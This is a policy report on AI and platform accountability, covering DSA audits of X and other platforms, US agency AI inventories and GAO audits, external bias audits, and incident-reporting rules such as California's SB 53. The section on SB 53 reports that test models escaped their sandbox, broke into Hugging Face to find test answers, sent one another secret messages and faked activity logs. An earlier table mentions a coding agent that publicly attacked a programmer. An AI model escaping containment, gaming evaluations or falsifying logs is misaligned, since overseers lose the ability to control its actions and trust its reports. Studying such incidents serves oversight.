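FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which covered X, was the only first-round audit to give negative opinions on risk management. FTI found that X had not fully assessed the risks of each of its recommendation systems. X treated its policy of showing some borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, only as a way to reduce risk and had not considered whether the policy also created risks. X told the auditors that it had separately assessed the risks of its use of data,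 but Albert reports that it never produced the document. FTI also found that accounts with large followings appeared to get different treatment when they broke the rules.

X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X declined to carry out the recommendations on risk because the Commission was still investigating, the law was unclear, and the Commission might later disagree with FTI. The act lets a platform reject recommendations if it gives reasons. Albert considers these reasons weak, and they would excuse inaction on almost any point under investigation.

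For the second round X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) divides X's 75 obligations as follows:

- 51 received a positive rating or a positive rating with comments.
- 14 had not come up in practice during the period, according to X, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures and not whether they worked.
- 10 received no conclusion because the Commission was investigating them. They included the duties on which FTI had been negative.

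BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of those ten. Without them, its opinion would have been "positive with comments". A reader who saw only the overall result would think the two auditors had agreed.

One of the 14 obligations that X said had not come up is to suspend users who often post clearly illegal content. That is surprising for a platform of X's size, and a year earlier FTI had described X as making such suspensions. X may have interpreted the duty narrowly. The auditors also seem to have differed over the protection of children, which was not among the ten points under investigation. FTI found X's controls insufficient because X relied on the age that users typed in. A year later, BDO gave no negative rating on that duty. X may have improved in the meantime, or BDO may have expected less.

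In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. FTI had criticised the archive's search function but found its contents compliant, and BDO had reached no conclusion on the archive. Although FTI was the tougher auditor, it missed at least part of a breach that the Commission found.

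X then had to propose a plan to correct its violations, which the European Commission accepted in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Another external auditor will assess the changes, and this time X must carry out every recommendation in full. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called the plan's audit measures insufficient. After receiving the board's opinion, the Commission clarified several points for X.

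### One rule, several tests

Auditors who do reach a conclusion may have tested quite different things. Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules. Users must be able to change how a platform selects content for them. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, or use sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation to target advertisements at anyone.

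| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| No profiling of minors for advertisements | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without a figure or method | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so left age checks unexamined |
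| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

EY tested YouTube and Facebook differently, so the choice of firm does not explain all the variation. But its reports on Facebook and Instagram, which are different services, were nearly identical. On recommendations, KPMG was the most candid about what it could not establish, and Solarova and colleagues point out that this made TikTok look worse. An auditor who tests less may therefore give a better rating. The comparison covers only four reports, and the researchers could not see the confidential annexes, where the auditors may have described more thorough tests.

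None of the advertising tests rules out indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" may reach much the same people by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

The variation arises partly because auditors avoid interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excludes opinions on legal interpretation, and the audit often uses Meta's own definitions. For example, Facebook counts a user as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the account in the region for 24 hours. Holznagel objects that EY is checking whether Meta follows its own version of the law. Still, the public would not know about the seven-violation threshold without the audit.

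EY goes further in a disclaimer in its YouTube report, stating that it gives no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. Each firm still rated compliance with duties that depend on how those systems behave.

### Simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose testing the systems directly, using accounts that auditors create and control. The auditor starts with a question and writes a script for each invented user that sets the user's age, interests and what they watch. Software follows the scripts on the real platform and records what the platform shows each account.

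Earlier research used test accounts to check the reasons TikTok gave users for recommending a video. For 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok said the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only that the feature was in place and displaying explanations would have missed this error.

For the rule on minors, the researchers would create one group of accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and another for users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and countries. Each account would first watch videos about its assigned interest, such as gaming, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests than the adults' accounts did, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

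This last step is a mistake, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose 30 percent of the adults' advertisements match their interests, compared with 20 percent of the teenagers'. With 50 advertisements in each group, the difference is not statistically significant, but with 500 it is (if each advertisement counts as an independent observation). So the same platform would fail the small test and pass the large one. Comparing teenagers with one another would be better. Half could watch gaming videos and half beauty videos, and then all could watch the same videos. If the first half then saw more gaming advertisements, the platform would be using their viewing history.

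The method has other limits, most of which Solarova and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors need new software for every platform and must adapt it for every question. Scripted users behave less naturally than real ones and cover only a small part of what people do. Repeated studies often fail to reproduce earlier results, partly because platforms change quickly. TikTok's explanation feature, for example, had disappeared by the time the researchers wrote their paper. Auditors who register a test account as a 15-year-old also can't see how the platform treats a 15-year-old who claims to be 25, unless they script that case too.

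Simulated users can't replace the other techniques either, since they provide no evidence about staffing, complaint procedures or a company's governance. Solarova and colleagues recommend combining them with the other techniques. They have run such studies themselves, so they have a professional interest in the method. They also describe it as highly independent, which is true when universities or journalists run the tests. It would be less independent if the platform's paid auditor ran them, because the platform would still choose who wrote the scripts.

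### Have platforms captured their auditors?

Audit capture means that auditors judge companies leniently because they depend on them. The obvious example is X, which received a critical audit, rejected its findings on risk and hired a firm that it could expect to give no opinion on risk. Albert asks whether the whole audit system has already been captured.

Two rounds of audits are too few to show how platforms treat auditors who give negative opinions. Of the 19 platforms with two audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Only X had received negative opinions on managing risks, so there is just one case to go on. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, because other EU audit rules require companies to do it periodically.

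The disclaimers are weak evidence that platforms have captured their auditors. They spare the client a negative opinion, but they also protect the auditor from being contradicted by the Commission, so an auditor might issue them even if someone else paid its fee. The fall in negative ratings is also weak evidence, because platforms may have improved.

Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. Meta (2024) described five fairly minor findings from its first audit, such as a missing option in Facebook Dating and missing detail in public reports. It had fixed two of them. Audit firms seem readier to criticise platforms on small, clear points than on large, disputed ones, which could reflect capture or ordinary professional caution.

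Pornhub is a stronger counterexample. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI has now rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the first rating, but has again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. The auditor seems independent, but the audit has still not changed what the platform does.

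The Commission could measure capture by randomly assigning auditors to some platforms and comparing their opinions with those of auditors whom platforms chose. It could also compare past opinions with its own findings as it completes more investigations. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. Rotation alone would not have helped at X, which could still have picked the most cautious firm available. Public appointment would have prevented that, but an auditor who followed the same guidance would still have reached no conclusion on those ten obligations.

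## Government auditors, agency self-reports and outside investigators

Large platforms in Europe choose and pay their own auditors. US federal agencies report on their own AI, and government auditors and outside investigators check some of what they report. An agency should know its systems best, but it has an interest in describing them favourably. Government auditors are independent of the agency and have a legal right to many of its records, but they can usually only recommend changes. Journalists, academics and campaigners often see only what they can test from outside or obtain under freedom of information laws, and they rely on publicity or the courts to force changes.

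### The April 2026 deadline

Memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). An independent compilation, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 of them as high-impact.

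The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes 15 of them by name, so it can't provide a government-wide compliance rate. Some agencies belong in more than one row of this table.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Told FedScoop that they met the requirements | Labor, NASA, Veterans Affairs (VA) |
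| Had gaps in their own published entries | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Moved systems out of the high-impact category | Energy, EPA |
| Listed no high-impact AI | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration (SBA) |
| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Used a waiver | Energy |
| Had posted no update and did not reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS) |

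The deadline had some effect. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. VA retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to an earlier stage, and it filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it kept in use. NASA appears in two rows because a spokesperson said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and monitoring procedures were still in development.

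Reclassifying a system removes the duty to apply the minimum practices. Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools and the EPA for a records management system. These changes may have been correct, but each agency decides whether the definition applies to its own systems, and so whether it must do the extra work, much as employers do under New York's hiring law. In January, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. For most of the 46, it argued that the software only supported a decision and was not its principal basis. In August, the government's personnel office similarly said that software that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)).

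DHS finally updated its safeguard entries in the summer. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, but it is unclear whether the deadline influenced that decision.

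Agencies have hardly used formal waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed 20 compliance plans in 2025, and none confirmed that the agency had approved one. The waiver in the April survey let Energy skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, although Energy didn't class the tool as high-impact. A low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency has to give reasons for a waiver and publish a summary, while DHS downgraded the travellers' tool without explaining why.

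### What a completed entry proves

Immigration agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints and search government databases for a match. ICE began using the app in May 2025, and reporters at 404 Media revealed it before it appeared in DHS's inventory. *US Department of Homeland Security*, an online explorer of that inventory, reproduces ICE's original entry, which lists testing before deployment as "in-progress". ICE gave much the same answer for the impact assessment, independent review, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process.

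In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. An agency can meet that requirement even if its safeguards are incomplete, because it can complete the form by stating that they are.

By the summer, ICE had changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no error rate. ICE also states that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching software, which the border agency runs. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal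 transparency standards.

A "yes" in one of these fields is an official's statement that a safeguard exists. It is slightly better evidence than a manual because someone has made the claim about a particular system and might have to defend it. The fields relevant to human review cover operator training and a fail-safe, and an agency can fill in both without knowing how many wrong matches its agents notice. A "yes" on training also doesn't mean that anyone has time to review. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

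The evidence on appeals is even thinner. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact systems. DHS marked the appeal process "not applicable" for Answer Engine, a high-impact airport screening tool that went live in June. Yet a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained. Even when an agency reports that a system has an appeal process, that doesn't show how many people appealed, how long they waited or how many won. A traveller who doesn't know that software flagged her is unlikely to appeal, however well designed the process is.

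Blank fields are also hard to interpret. According to the compilation of the federal inventory, roughly seven in ten agencies provided no information for each safeguard. Some of those agencies may have no high-impact AI to report on, so this does not mean that seven in ten broke the rules.

### What government auditors found

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries of an internal inventory that had 126 active uses. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. One entry covered three uses of the same model. The IRS had built it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then adopted it to choose whom to audit for non-compliance. GAO wanted a separate entry for each use because their risks could differ, as could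 whether they were high-impact. IRS officials disagreed, saying that all three uses had a similar goal.

The inventory omitted some systems entirely. The criminal investigation unit had left out several tools that gather online information to build cases. The IRS had also left out the facial recognition that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for that contract told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. An agency therefore doesn't always know the most about its own systems, especially those it buys. In early 2025 the IRS also suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because staff cuts had shrunk the team responsible, and it then accepted partial entries.

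GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes, found that the SBA published no AI inventory until March 2026, although the first federal requirement dates from 2020. Officials couldn't explain the delay to GAO and cited staff turnover and missing documents. FedScoop reports that the SBA had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. The agency began using machine learning in 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans but has since stopped. It was one of the agencies that listed no high-impact AI in April. In September its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

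These audits mostly tested whether agencies had described their AI properly. The Netherlands Court of Audit went further in 2022 and examined nine algorithms of varying complexity used by Dutch public bodies. It checked each against requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, unauthorised access and poor control over performance. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in software that predicted where crime would occur.

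Nine algorithms chosen by an auditor can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole Dutch government, but the Court had access that no outsider would have had. For its next large study, in 2024, it surveyed organisations instead of retesting the six algorithms that had failed. The survey counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had entered only about 5 percent in the public algorithm register. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the American inventories.

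A US health audit shows how a system in daily use can fall outside the rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, gives staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), examined 135 instructions for the tools that staff had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, most commonly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care.

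VA had not classed either chat tool as needing the minimum practices, though it had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool with similar functions, as high-impact. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of individual users, which makes the clinician the main safeguard. But VA could not measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care, and it did not label AI-drafted notes so that they could be found later. It therefore couldn't readily check whether clinicians were catching the errors. VA's April report of full compliance may have been accurate for the 90 systems on its list, which did not include the two chat tools.

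The inspector general had sent VA a preliminary warning in January, and VA responded by improving communication between its AI and patient safety teams. VA agreed with the later recommendations to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact and to monitor their risks, and agreed "in principle" with a third recommendation, on oversight. The audit identified a risk to patients but did not establish how many notes contained errors.

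Auditors' access also depends on the agency's cooperation. GAO spent 18 months examining how six agencies had protected data from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Four provided incomplete information, and the SBA and VA did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, and GAO could not establish whether staff had followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). The audit concerned data security, not automated decisions, but an agency could withhold records of a risk score in the same way. When agencies don't act, GAO can turn to Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Defense Department to carry out earlier recommendations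 on AI.

### Do companies fix what outsiders expose?

Outside investigators have no such route, but publicity can work quickly. The best-known test of this began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe to test three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. All three did worst on women with darker skin. The study named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++.

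In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' updated products in August 2018. They added products by Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
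| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The evidence that they improved is strong, because the researchers repeated the original test instead of relying on the companies' statements. The evidence that naming them caused the improvement is weaker, because Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, have no earlier figures. They might also have improved, or might have been worse from the start. The named companies also knew which kinds of faces the researchers would use, and may have improved more on those than on others. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women but still misclassified about one in six.

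Outsiders had unusually favourable conditions. Anyone could send photographs to these products and compare the answers with the known correct ones, and a customer who disliked the results could switch to a competitor. Welfare agencies rarely let outsiders submit invented claims to their software, and claimants can't switch to a different agency.

In a case more typical of welfare, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to select claims to investigate for possible fraud. The claims are for advances on universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's own fairness analysis under freedom of information law, and the *Guardian* reported it in December 2024. The analysis covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups. The department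 had not yet analysed race or sex.

The department kept the system, replying that the tool did not replace human judgement and that a caseworker always looked at the available information before deciding. This reply did not address the disparity in who gets investigated. A caseworker may clear someone whom the software wrongly flagged, but only after an investigation that similar people in another group were less likely to face. Correcting the disparity would require changing how the software selects claims, which a caseworker reviewing a single file cannot do. The disparity does not prove unlawful discrimination, since groups can differ in how often their claims contain errors. The published version left out details that outsiders would need to judge this.

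The charity found the disparity only because the department had looked for it and had to release part of the result. In the United States, the EPA refused to release the impact assessments for its high-impact AI. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) announced an appeal by two campaign groups in September. Without these assessments, outsiders have little more evidence than the "yes" in the inventory.

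### How often findings lead to corrections

GAO tracks whether its recommendations are implemented, which provides the closest thing to a correction rate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies after finding incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 AI inventories. GAO's published notes, written in 2024, list four recommendations as implemented and all 15 recommendations to correct an inventory as still open.

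GAO requires more than an agency's report of progress before it closes a recommendation. It checked the new inventory VA submitted, found required information missing and left the recommendation open. The EPA's recommendation also stayed open because the agency said it had updated its inventory but did not supply a copy. This is a stronger test than letting an organisation close its own findings, though it still covers only the paperwork, not the decisions.

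Four out of 35 probably understates what agencies will eventually fix, because the recommendations were less than a year old when GAO wrote the notes. GAO normally measures implementation after four years, by which time agencies have carried out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations across all subjects. In 2024 GAO found gaps in DHS's inventory, but two years later it found the required information there. GAO still listed VA's recommendation as open in September 2025.

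The fix behind a closed recommendation may not last. GAO closed one because a presidential order of October 2023 set out the actions and deadlines GAO had asked for, but the next president rescinded that order in January 2025. Of the other three, two concerned schemes for moving staff between agencies and one the Transportation Department's powers to regulate AI. None required an agency to change how a system treats the people it makes decisions about.

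## Incident reporting and escalation rules

Auditors look for problems on a schedule, but incident response starts only when someone notices harm. Even then, the process can stop at any of several stages before another organisation learns from the incident. The table traces the duplicate payslips at the benefits agency through these stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the incident can get lost |
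|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone connects a dozen complaints about stopped payments | Each complaint goes to a different caseworker |
| Recognised as AI-related | Staff trace the complaints to the income check | Staff blame the employers' paperwork |
| Judged serious enough | A manager decides that the problem meets the criteria for reporting | The manager assesses each stopped payment alone |
| Reported | The agency tells the regulator and the software supplier | The manager fears blame and waits |
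| Investigated | Someone finds that the check counts duplicate filings twice | The regulator files the report and asks nothing |
| Corrected | The agency stops the check and repays everyone it affected | The agency repays only those who complained |
| Shared | Other agencies with the same software hear about the fault | The report stays confidential |

If each of the seven stages loses 10 percent of the incidents that reach it, 48 percent get through all of them (0.9^7). If each loses 20 percent, 21 percent get through. These loss rates are invented, because nobody seems to have followed a set of automated-decision incidents from the first harm to the shared lesson. Most of the available research concerns escalation criteria, the rules for when staff must report an incident or pass it to a higher authority.

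### Ten incidents and a flowchart

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether such criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They borrowed ideas from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety and arranged eight criteria in a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of use, such as military use?
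3. Is it one of a few types that always count, such as AI help with a biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a scale of one to five?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
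8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw in other systems?

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches severity level 4 and crosses borders. "Alert" is for lesser incidents that other countries should know about, and "discard" is for those that need no international response. The researchers then applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
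|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code; sexualised images of real people made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; propaganda planted in chatbots' training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed AI's role; Israeli military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

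The researchers tested their own framework on paper, using only ten incidents. They also decided which results were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. All ten incidents were already public, so the test can't show how many incidents go unnoticed. It also can't measure false alarms, because it included no batch of trivial incidents. None of the ten involved a welfare, hiring or court decision.

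Two of the five escalations are also questionable. Neither the Grok images nor the harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and Gomez and colleagues escalated them because of the combined effect, but the scale has no rule for combining categories. Someone who applied the scale strictly might have escalated only three incidents.

The school shooting was excluded because AI had not caused it. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but people at the company allegedly did not pass the warning on. A framework that excludes cases at the outset if AI did not cause the harm will therefore miss some failures of incident response.

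### Four causes of under-detection

Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that make rules miss incidents, based on the walkthrough and a reading of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. They did not apply either law to the ten incidents.

The first pattern is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), though Gomez and colleagues quote a version that adds property damage. A developer can detect the theft but usually can't see what the thieves do with the model. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would require reports before any harm occurs only if there is little time to intervene,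 severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result.

Rules that require reporting only after harm occurs also exclude near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99 percent of those reports and left the hospital with little to learn from.

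Other rules assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, although the total harm was far greater. DORA, the EU's rules for banks and insurers, requires firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. SB 53 has no such provision. The same gap would matter at the benefits agency, where a thousand stopped payments are an emergency even though each one alone is a routine complaint.

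A threshold can also be impossible to test in practice. The AI Act counts a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a serious incident. To apply that threshold, a company needs a list of the relevant obligations and some sign in its own data that it has broken one. Of the ways a threshold can fail, this is probably the one that matters most for automated decisions about people. The supplier of a hiring tool can see from its logs that the tool ranks women lower than men, but it can't tell from them whether a court would find that unlawful.

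Precise numerical thresholds can exclude serious harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds. DORA's thresholds are lower and cover several types of impact, including failures that affect more than 100,000 clients, last over 24 hours or cost more than €100,000.

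The fourth pattern is harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental distress. Because this harm is ongoing, a reporting rule built around events has no date from which to count 15 days. If the rule treats the harm as an incident anyway, it is always triggered and staff learn to ignore it.

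### Monitoring against a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in how often harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects would trigger escalation.

Suppose the benefits agency stops 10,000 payments a month and later finds that an average of 40 were stopped because of a software error. If errors occur independently, the monthly count would typically vary by about 6 (the square root of 40) by chance. The agency could set its tolerance at 60, which is 20 errors above the average, or about three times that variation. A month with 75 errors would then lead to an investigation, although none of the 75 cases would have done so alone.

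The method needs agreed categories of harm, then continuous monitoring, then thresholds. AI companies haven't yet agreed on the categories. OpenAI measures signs of mental distress, while Anthropic has measured conversations with the potential to disempower users, so nobody can add their figures together. Both companies published one-off research rather than a continuous series. There are also too few recorded incidents for a reliable baseline, and the companies hold most of the data.

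A more basic weakness is that a baseline treats steady harm as normal. If the agency's income check has counted payslips twice since its first day, the victims are already part of the average of 40 and will never trigger an alarm. The agency would also need a fixed ceiling, chosen before launch, above which it would stop the check whatever the trend. Gomez and colleagues also cite a Bank of England rule of this kind, which requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable.

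### What SB 53 has caught so far

An incident soon tested SB 53's triggers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models with their usual restrictions reduced. The models found a flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing, quotes a Politico report that the models took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Mission Local reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

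A state official told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. No one died or was physically injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. SB 53 has one trigger that requires no harm, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But according to Mission Local, that trigger applies only outside an evaluation, and these models were taking a test. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart would probably have sent the incident straight to "escalate" as a loss of control.

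OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and the disclosure led to others. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a policy manager at Anthropic says that her company then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the evidence but found it only after another company's incident gave it a reason to look. An incident that stays confidential can't prompt other companies to check their own logs.

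California has published almost nothing about the reports it receives. The state's emergency services office, Cal OES, promises confidentiality on its page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and gives no figures there. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Anonymised yearly totals are due from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying. The European Commission does not appear to have published a count either, though it has been entitled since August 2025 to serious incident reports from the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

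As with New York's missing bias audits, outsiders can't tell whether companies had nothing to report or broke the law, and the yearly totals alone won't show which. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law.

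### Medical devices and cars

Older reporting systems have much more data. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers, who submit them because the law requires it. This suggests that a purely voluntary system would have received far fewer reports.

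Many of these reports lack the detail needed to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25 percent). Another 148 (34 percent) contained too little information to tell, even though the manufacturers had noticed and reported the incidents.

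Incident reports are also hard to connect to corrections. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Some recalls may have followed incident reports, and others a manufacturer's own tests. Unless the FDA records what prompted each recall, researchers can't tell from the number of recalls whether reporting works.

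Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Its first data release covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022 and listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 130 of vehicles designed to drive themselves. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so the count doesn't show that Tesla's cars were more dangerous. NHTSA also lacked figures for how far each company's cars had driven with the software on, so it couldn't calculate crash rates.

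The best-known failure of this system involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

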